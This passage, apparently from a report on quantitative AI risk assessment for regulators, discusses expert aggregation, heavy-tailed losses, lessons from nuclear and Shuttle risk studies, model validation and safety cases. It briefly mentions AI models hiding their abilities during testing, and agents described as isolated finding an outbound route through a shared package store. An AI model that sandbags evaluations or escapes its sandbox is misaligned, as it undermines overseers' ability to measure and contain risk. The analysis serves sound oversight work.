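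The arithmetic average is right if one of the experts is correct and nobody knows which. There is then an even chance that the probability is 10%, which alone adds five percentage points to the average. The geometric average makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same quantity and their errors tend to be multiplicative, so that one is about as likely to be ten times too high as the other is to be ten times too low.

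Both the arithmetic and the geometric average can give one person too much influence. If nine experts say 1 in 1,000 and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic average is 1.1%, with more than nine tenths of it due to the tenth expert. The geometric average is about 1 in 630. But if one of two experts says 1 in a billion and the other says 1 in 10, the geometric average is 1 in 100,000, so a sufficiently confident expert can almost cancel a colleague's warning. If any expert answers zero, the geometric average is zero. The median limits the influence of extreme answers in both directions, but it also leaves out the views of a well-informed minority.

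Murray and colleagues pick an expert at random for each run, which effectively applies the arithmetic rule. In the simulation based on human experts' estimates, the mean increase in risk was higher than three quarters of the simulated values because a few very high values pulled it up. An official who acts on that mean is relying heavily on the most worried experts.

For a limit on the probability of severe harm, the arithmetic average seems the safer default, because a small chance that the worried expert is right can account for most of the expected harm. But a single careless or exaggerated answer can then block a model. The regulator should therefore choose the rule for combining estimates before anyone gives one, and look closely at the answers that most affect the result. When two reasonable rules lead to opposite verdicts, the regulator will learn more by finding out why the experts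 disagree than by arguing about which rule to use.

### Losses with heavy tails

Adult heights vary little enough that measuring a thousand people gives a good estimate of the average. But with cyberattacks, epidemics and wars, one event may do more damage than all the others combined. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed.

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of heavy-tailed losses. If m is the smallest loss, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The average loss is m × α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The table uses a smallest loss of $100,000.

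| α | Average loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Share of the average from the worst 1 in 1,000 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200,000 | 1 in 100 million | 3% |
| 1.5 | $300,000 | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 1.2 | $600,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 32% |
| 1.1 | $1.1 million | 1 in 25,000 | 53% |

With α at 1.1, more than half of the average comes from losses so rare that an analyst with 500 records will probably have none of them, so the average of the recorded losses will usually be too low. Fitting a curve to the records still leaves the average very uncertain. If 100 losses give an estimate of 1.2 for α, the 95% interval runs from about 0.96 to 1.44. The average loss is about $330,000 if α is 1.44 and infinite if α is 0.96. Real losses can't exceed the world's wealth, so the true average is finite, but with a tail that heavy the estimate depends on the ceiling the analyst chooses.

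Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind. They asked experts for the average damage per attack and a range around it, and people find it hard to allow for rare disasters when answering such questions. The researchers recommend modelling the tail separately.

For years, the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate the cost of a specified attack from the buildings and businesses it covers, without any record of similar attacks. Doing this for AI risks would give regulators much better figures for severity, at least for insured losses.

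Agreeing on the cost of an attack does not tell insurers how often to expect it. Suppose they agree that a certain AI-assisted attack on payment systems would cost $50 billion. If its yearly probability could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, it adds between $5 million and $500 million to the average yearly loss. Instead of the average, a decision-maker might do better to ask for the probability that losses exceed a few fixed amounts, such as $1 billion and $100 billion. These probabilities do not depend on an arbitrary ceiling on losses, as the average does, but they do not give a single dollar figure that is easy to compare with the cost of reducing the risk.

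### Intervals instead of distributions

An analyst may know the lowest and highest plausible values of a quantity but have no good reason to prefer one probability distribution between them. Choosing one anyway adds information that the analyst doesn't have. The simplest alternative is to carry the limits through the calculation. With the success rate in the ransomware baseline held at 6.4%, the yearly damage is $1.7 million if every other factor takes its low value and $2.4 billion if every other factor takes its high value.

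This interval is very wide, partly because its upper end assumes that all the factors take their highest values together, which is unlikely. If the limit for this scenario were $5 billion a year, the analyst could still report that the estimate stays below it for any combination of values within the ranges, without having to defend a probability distribution. If the limit were $500 million, the analyst could not tell from the interval whether the estimate exceeds it.

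An analyst with partial knowledge of losses can use a probability box, or p-box, which gives the lowest and highest probability that a loss will be at least a given size, for every size. Suppose the analyst knows only that no attack costs less than $0.1 million and that the average cost is $0.8 million. The chance that an attack costs $5 million or more can't exceed (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ (5 − 0.1), or 14%, because more frequent losses of that size would push the average above $0.8 million. For $50 million, the highest possible chance is 1.4%. The lowest is zero in both cases, because every attack might cost exactly $0.8 million. The risk would therefore meet a rule that allows a 5% chance of a $50 million loss, but might not meet one that allows only 1%.

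Dempster–Shafer theory lets an analyst leave some belief unassigned. If the evidence gives 30% support to an attack working and 50% to it failing, the other 20% is unassigned, and the probability of success lies between 30% and 50%. A credal network is a Bayesian network with ranges of probabilities in its tables instead of single values.

Murray and colleagues say these methods represent ignorance cleanly, but chose not to use them because they can take a lot of computing and make models hard to compare. For an official, a bigger drawback is that an interval contains no best estimate. Knowing that a $20 million safeguard would prevent between $1 million and $800 million of damage does little to help an official decide whether it is worth its price. A regulator that always acted on the upper end would be strictest about the risks it knows least about, including some that are small. Intervals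 are most useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on a distribution that nobody can defend.

### Several models side by side

All of these methods assume that the analyst has specified the right scenario. An event tree, a Bayesian network and a simulation of attackers and defenders could give different totals from the same evidence. Jackson and colleagues report in a workshop paper a growing consensus that the field should keep several models and compare them, instead of trying to build a single correct one.

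Comparing models can show which assumptions matter. If a model with fixed defences predicts $900 million of damage a year and one in which hospitals improve their defences predicts $50 million, the hospitals' response is worth studying next. The models may also support the same decision despite their different totals. If vetting customers prevents more damage than limiting each account's use in both models, a developer can start with vetting. But this ranking won't help a regulator judge whether damage would exceed a limit of $200 million a year, because one total is above the limit and the other is below it.

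Weather forecasters combine models by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that this produces more reliable probabilities than the unweighted set of forecasts. Forecasters can set the weights by checking their models against the weather every day, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the analyst has to choose them. Suppose three models put the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%. Equal weights give 1.5%, while weights of 60%, 30% and 10% give 0.6%. If the limit is 1%, the choice of weights determines whether the estimate exceeds it, just as the choice of averaging rule did for the two experts.

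Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share inputs. All nine of SaferAI's models rely on the same two hacking tests. Murray and colleagues point out that if an AI model hides its abilities during testing, or the testers fail to bring them out, every risk model that uses the results will underestimate the risk. A tenth model based on the same tests wouldn't reveal the problem, but one based on incident records might.

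Running several models takes more work than running one, and it lets a developer publish only the lowest total. A regulator that accepts several models should ask for all the results, including those from models the developer abandoned.

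## Checking a risk model and deciding what a regulator may use it for

A regulator that receives a total still has to decide how far to trust it. Nobody can compare an estimated probability of an AI catastrophe with the outcome, because no such catastrophe has happened. But some assessments of reactors and spacecraft are old enough to compare with later events. Some of these had structural faults, such as a missing scenario, and others had bad numbers. Officials also sometimes used a result for something it could not support.

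### How older assessments turned out

The press release for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance that someone living near a nuclear plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. After complaints from Congress, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method of fault trees and event trees sound. They couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error ranges were too narrow. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study had no adequate way to quantify common-cause failures. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could not check them properly.

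In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, judged the estimates more favourably. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that at worst they were too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and that they were probably pessimistic.

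The study's account of what contributed to the risk proved more reliable than its estimate of the total risk. It had found that small leaks, operating disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a small leak and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

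*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the study's prediction with what later happened at reactors worldwide. The study predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By 2014 there had been three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, counting Fukushima once although three reactors melted there. If the prediction had been right for reactors everywhere, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the study covered American plants and only one of the accidents happened in the United States.

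Most of the shortfall came from the model's structure. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the Three Mile Island meltdown mainly to poor control-room instruments, which the study had not considered. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that the risk analyses of the time did not cover.

The assessments of the Fukushima plants were narrower still. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the owner had estimated the frequency of core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year. Its analysts considered only events that began inside the plant, and Japan had no guidelines for assessing tsunamis probabilistically. The figure may have been reasonable for internal failures, but it was not an estimate of the plant's total risk. The analysts also assessed each reactor separately, so their scenarios for a loss of power assumed that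 a neighbouring reactor could supply electricity. In March 2011 the tsunami cut off power to several reactors at once. An AI developer whose plan for a failed filter relies on a second filter in the same data centre similarly assumes that one event won't disable both.

Estimates for the Space Shuttle varied even more. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he contrasted the estimates of NASA's managers with those of its engineers. Benjamin and colleagues list several other estimates.

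| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Calculation made in 2011 for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Actual record | 2 losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68 |

Challenger broke up on the space shuttle program's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. That record was about 800 times as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, so one accident was enough to discredit their estimate. A later risk model, which includes what NASA learned from its accidents, puts the risk at 1 in 12. That figure could also be wrong, and the flight record was only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 12 as at 1 in 100.

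Hamlin (2011) calculated in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them. According to Benjamin and colleagues, a change in how NASA applied insulating foam to the fuel tank unexpectedly increased the risk by about 80%. They estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the true risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found. This gap again came from the model's structure, because analysts had missed or underrated entire accident scenarios.

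They propose leaving a margin for such routes. With a factor of five, a developer that must keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 would have to show a calculated risk below 1 in 50,000. The right factor depends on the technology. Among early rockets, it was about ten for the Soyuz family, which Soviet engineers designed in a hurry, three for Atlas, and close to one for Delta, which reused proven parts of an older rocket. Nobody has measured it for AI. New designs and rushed schedules suggest a large factor, and AI developers also face opponents who search for missed routes, which rocket engineers did not.

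### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

An analyst can start with a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time across its plausible range and recalculating the total to find out which inputs matter. Suppose a regulator's limit is 15 successful attacks a year. The event tree for hospitals gave 7.2 with AI, which is under the limit.

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Successful attacks a year |
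|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 400 | 200–800 | 3.6–14.4 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.40 | 0.30–0.50 | 5.4–9.0 |
| Chance of taking over an account | 0.30 | 0.10–0.60 | 2.4–14.4 |
| Chance of encrypting the records | 0.15 | 0.12–0.18 | 5.8–8.6 |

Better evidence about attempts or account takeovers would narrow the range of the total far more than better evidence about the other two inputs. Changing one input at a time never takes the total above 15, but if attempts and account takeovers both have their highest values, the hospitals should expect 28.8 successful attacks a year. A more capable AI model could easily raise both, so the analyst should also vary them together.

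Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. One measure of importance is the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. In the hospital example, AI caused six extra attacks a year by doubling the attempts and raising their chance of success. Doubling the attempts adds 1.2 attacks if it happens first and 3.6 if it happens second, so its Shapley value is 2.4. The higher chance of success accounts for the other 3.6. If a second panel's estimates reversed this order, the first panel's estimates would be weak grounds for spending money on one problem before the other.

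Neither check can find a missing scenario. The analysts at Fukushima could have varied every number in their models without discovering the danger from a tsunami.

Back-testing compares a model's predictions with real events. This is possible only for harms that happen often, which excludes catastrophes. SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms implies about 280 successful attacks a year with the AI of October 2025. Suppose investigators later count 150 in a year. If the true average were 280, chance would rarely move a year's count by more than about 33, so the model appears to predict far too many attacks. But if only half of victims report an attack, the model predicts about 140 recorded attacks, which is close to 150. The analyst therefore has to estimate the reporting rate before running the test, so that the estimate is not chosen to make the model pass.

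Counts of attacks may be a better test of a risk model than dollar losses, because estimates of damage vary so widely. It is also hard to show that AI caused a change, because AI models and attacks improve over the same period. A risk model that passes the test may still be wrong about catastrophes, which can involve different attackers and targets. For example, accurate predictions of ransomware are little evidence that a model can predict sabotage of a power grid.

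Controlled trials can test a single step of a risk model. In an uplift study, researchers give an AI model to some people but not others and compare how well the two groups complete a task. Suppose a risk model predicts that AI raises novices' success at one step of an attack from 20% to 35%. Researchers give the AI model to half of 200 novices and observe exactly those rates. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 27 percentage points. The trial would show that the AI model helps, but the true effect could still be nearly twice the prediction or almost nothing. In the real trial of laboratory skills, forecasters had expected AI to more than double novices' success, but the researchers found no significant effect.

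The analyst should publish the prediction before the trial starts, as SaferAI's researchers hope to do for cyber studies. A trial of one step still doesn't test the connections between steps, which was the problem in the hospital example with experts and novices.

Testing the reviewers is a check that needs fewer resources. SaferAI replaced three of twelve probabilities with false figures, wrote false reasons to support them, and gave all twelve to a cybersecurity expert to review. The expert knew that some values might be false, but not which ones.

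| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator's rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | This step would not be a significant obstacle |

SaferAI counts this as three out of three, and the expert pushed towards the original figure each time. But two of the objections were mild, and a reviewer who catches only 37% of false estimates could still catch all three. A larger trial should also count how many genuine estimates reviewers reject, since someone who objected to everything would catch every planted error. The three false figures also partly cancel out. Their product is 19%, against 32% for the originals, so a reviewer who looked only at the combined probability might have missed the errors.

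In the most demanding check, a second team builds its own model from the same evidence without seeing the first team's result. If one team estimates the total risk at 0.1% and the other at 3%, they can compare the models step by step to find where they diverge. The NRC compares its own plant models with the operators' assessments, then either revises its models or records the technical disagreement. Building a second model doesn't help with errors in evidence that both teams use, such as a test that an AI model failed on purpose.

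### Recording assumptions and noticing when they expire

A risk model depends on many assumptions, which its users tend to forget once they have the total. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a register of the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and the analyst's confidence in that evidence. An analyst can also record the event that would require a new estimate. Part of an invented register for the hospitals might look like this.

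| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals make 400 attempts a year | Two years of hospital reports | Medium | More than 50 attempts in a month |
| With AI, intruders take over an account 30% of the time | Trial with 60 testers in March 2026 | Low | A new AI model does better on the same network |
| Vetting keeps out most criminal groups | Developer's review of closed accounts | Low | Police find vetted accounts for sale |
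| Hospitals can restore records within two days | Drills at 5 of the 40 hospitals | Medium | Restoration takes longer in a real attack |

The first trigger, a monthly count above 50, is a compromise between detecting a real increase quickly and avoiding false alarms. If attempts average 400 a year, or about 33 a month, chance alone would take the count above 50 only about once in 30 years. A trigger of 40 would detect a real increase sooner but would cause a false alarm about once a year.

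Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule was not enough. Such evidence could be a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, or the failure of a core assumption. A yearly review can come too late when AI is changing quickly and waste effort when nothing has changed. A deadline for the next review is still useful in case nobody notices a trigger.

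METR's research indicates how quickly a risk model can become outdated. METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and has found that this length doubles within months. Suppose it doubles every 3.6 months. It would then more than double during a four-month assessment and grow tenfold in a year. Risk need not grow in proportion, because a tenfold increase in task length may make some attacks possible and leave others unchanged. But an analyst who estimates a step in the risk model using the best AI model in January can't assume that the estimate will still hold in December. If the next review were six months away, the safety margin would have to allow for AI models that can complete tasks about three times as long.

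Someone also has to monitor the triggers. Developers have the logs of how people use their AI models, security companies know about new attacks, and hospitals know about their own backups. Unless a law or contract makes one organisation responsible for collecting this information, a register can go out of date without anyone noticing.

### Matching the use to the evidence

The distinction the NRC drew in 1979 also applies to AI. As Jackson and colleagues argue, a risk model can be good enough for one decision but not another, and even estimates known to be too low can help rank safeguards.

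| Use | What the analyst must show | When an error in the total matters |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to study next | Which inputs affect the result most | Rarely |
| Ranking safeguards | Which one prevents more harm | When the error affects the safeguards differently |
| Refusing a release | The risk is above the limit | When the estimate is too high |
| Approving a release | The risk is below the limit | When the estimate is too low |

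A risk model can rank safeguards correctly even when its estimate of the total risk is far off, but omitting some kinds of scenario can make the ranking wrong. Suppose a model predicts that vetting customers would prevent 40% of attacks on hospitals and that limiting each account's use would prevent 25%. If the true number of attacks is ten times the estimate, vetting is still better. But if the model leaves out criminals who buy vetted accounts from other people, allowing for them might reduce the benefit of vetting to 15%, making limits on use the better option.

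A risk total based on an incomplete list of scenarios is usually a lower bound. A regulator can justify refusing a release if a sound lower bound is above the limit, but can never use a lower bound to justify an approval, because the true risk may be higher.

To approve a release, an official needs an upper bound on the risk that they can defend against criticism. Suppose a developer's best estimate is one in 100,000 a year and the limit is one in 10,000. Replacing uncertain inputs with cautious values raises the estimate to one in 25,000. Multiplying by five to allow for missing scenarios, a factor taken from the Shuttle, raises it to one in 5,000. The AI model now fails, although the best estimate was a tenth of the limit.

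The developer could fairly object that enough cautious assumptions would block any product, and that there is no special reason to apply a factor from spaceflight to AI. The regulator can partly answer these objections by publishing the required level of confidence in advance and by reducing the margin for a developer that produces better evidence. It can't drop the margin altogether without assuming that the list of scenarios is complete. When the data can't support any credible upper bound, Lewis and colleagues still seem right to recommend that analysts describe the limits of their knowledge and that nobody press them to quantify what they cannot.

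### Who builds, audits and sees the model

Some participants in the workshop argued that developers should have to build at least the first version of a risk model, since they know most about their systems. Outside evaluators would then check, challenge or extend it using their own information. This division saves the regulator a lot of work, but it also lets the developer choose the scenarios, and an evaluator who checks only the arithmetic would miss any scenario the developer had left out.

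The regulator therefore needs enough expertise to question the model's structure. Japan's nuclear regulator had no specialist PRA staff and in 2003 let plant operators decide whether to perform the assessments. US practice also has gaps, since the NRC examines an operator's assessment in detail only when the operator uses it to support a licence change.

Workshop participants agreed more readily that an organisation should not audit a risk model it helped a developer build. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning evaluators at random, so that a developer can't choose a lenient one. This would work only if there were enough qualified evaluators, and participants heard that both risk modelling and AI testing are short of resources.

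Publishing a whole model could help attackers, because a good attack tree shows which steps are hardest and how to get past them. Participants favoured several levels of disclosure. The public might see the general findings, while trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and parameters. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than the raw values, which can be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. However, outsiders can't point out scenarios a developer missed if they can't see which ones it considered.

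Companies may also hesitate to report a danger before they have a remedy, because a plaintiff could use the report against them. Jackson and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith disclosures. Participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral body set up because aviation companies were reluctant to share information directly with regulators. A government would need to draft the protection narrowly, so that a company could not escape liability for a known danger by reporting it and then doing nothing.

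If several groups build models, someone has to compare them. A body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews independent research and presents a common view, could do this. But participants noted that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of warming. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates. A smaller expert body could act faster, but might struggle to win trust or get access to companies' data.

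### Fixed requirements, safety cases and proofs

A regulator could avoid many of these difficulties by relying less on probabilities. Touzet and colleagues compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and find that all five also use fixed requirements. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and bank regulators test whether a bank would survive a specified severe recession. Both requirements can be passed or failed without anyone estimating how likely the event is.

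The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the crew can recover from flooding. Engineers must supply evidence that others can verify, such as measurements, test results and records of where materials came from. The Navy does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them in this way. Analysts do use them for new technologies that have no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries on submarines, to help improve the design.

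In a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticised the use of classical PRA for AI. Jackson and colleagues cite her in arguing that analysts can't list the failures of an opaque system in open-ended use. Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which a system may operate and assessing it within them. This would suit the county's benefits agent, which does only one job. For a general-purpose AI model, it would mean assessing each use separately or forbidding the uses nobody has assessed.

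Her criticism also applies to fixed requirements, since a regulator must know which failures to require protection against. In 2002, Japan's civil engineers published a fixed method for assessing tsunamis that didn't use probabilities, yet the wave of 2011 was far higher than Fukushima's defences could withstand. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that AI makes this problem worse. Nobody can list a stable set of accidents for a system with so many possible behaviours or safely test a real loss of control, and an AI model may find ways around a rule.

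A safety case is more flexible. The developer claims that a system is safe for a stated purpose, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence. The evidence can include tests, proofs, compliance with standards or the results of a risk model. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case can't replace searching for scenarios, because the developer looks for enough evidence to support a conclusion rather than looking for every way the system could cause harm. They cite Nancy Leveson's criticism that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence against it. Leveson thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe.

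Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI aim for stronger assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others, describes a system that combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system satisfies that statement. Touzet and colleagues want much more research of this kind. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that only a proof could assure this.

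A proof would be valuable, but it would apply only to the modelled world. Even if the county could prove that its agent never suspends a payment before a caseworker has recorded a phone call, an eligible claimant could lose her home because a caseworker recorded a call that never happened. A proof could therefore reduce the need for probabilities, but someone would still have to estimate how often the real world departs from the model. No such proof exists for today's most capable AI models.

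Regulators can set fixed requirements for the systems around an AI model before they have a validated risk model. If the county removes its agent's ability to send email, the payslip attack can't succeed by email, however likely it was before. Engineers can verify the change directly. They should also look for other ways the agent could send information out, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found one in a shared package store.

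The strongest arrangement is probably the one nuclear regulators use, in which a plant must pass fixed tests and analysts also use PRA to look for dangerous combinations that the tests don't cover. For AI, a regulator could require certain protections whatever the estimated risk, use a risk model to find weak points and compare further safeguards, and have the developer present all the evidence in a safety case. The developer would have to meet both the fixed requirements and a limit on risk. Meeting two standards would take more work, and some AI models that would have caused no harm would fail one of them.

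### Questions for a submitted assessment

An official who can't rebuild a model can still learn a good deal by asking the developer these questions.

1. What decision is this assessment meant to support, and is its main figure a best estimate, a lower bound or an upper bound?
2. Which version of the AI system does it cover, with which tools, safeguards and users, and what has changed since the tests?
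3. Whose losses does the figure include, over what period, and compared with what baseline?
4. Who searched for scenarios, which ones did they leave out, and how much probability did they reserve for causes they had not thought of?
5. Which single event could disable several safeguards, and what is the total if it does?
6. For the three inputs that affect the total most, did the estimates come from measurements, from experts or from another AI model?
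7. Could the AI system have recognised the tests and hidden its abilities, and what did the developer do to find out?
8. How far apart were the experts, and would a different way of combining their answers change the verdict?
9. Which plausible combination of inputs would put the total above the limit?
10. Which of the model's earlier predictions turned out wrong, and what does it predict for the next six months that somebody could check?
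11. Who tried to prove the assessment wrong, who paid them, and which of their criticisms did the developer reject?
12. What other estimates or models did the developer produce and leave out of the submission?
13. Which events would make the assessment out of date, and who is responsible for noticing them?
14. Which protections must work even if every probability in the assessment is wrong, and how can an outsider verify that they do?
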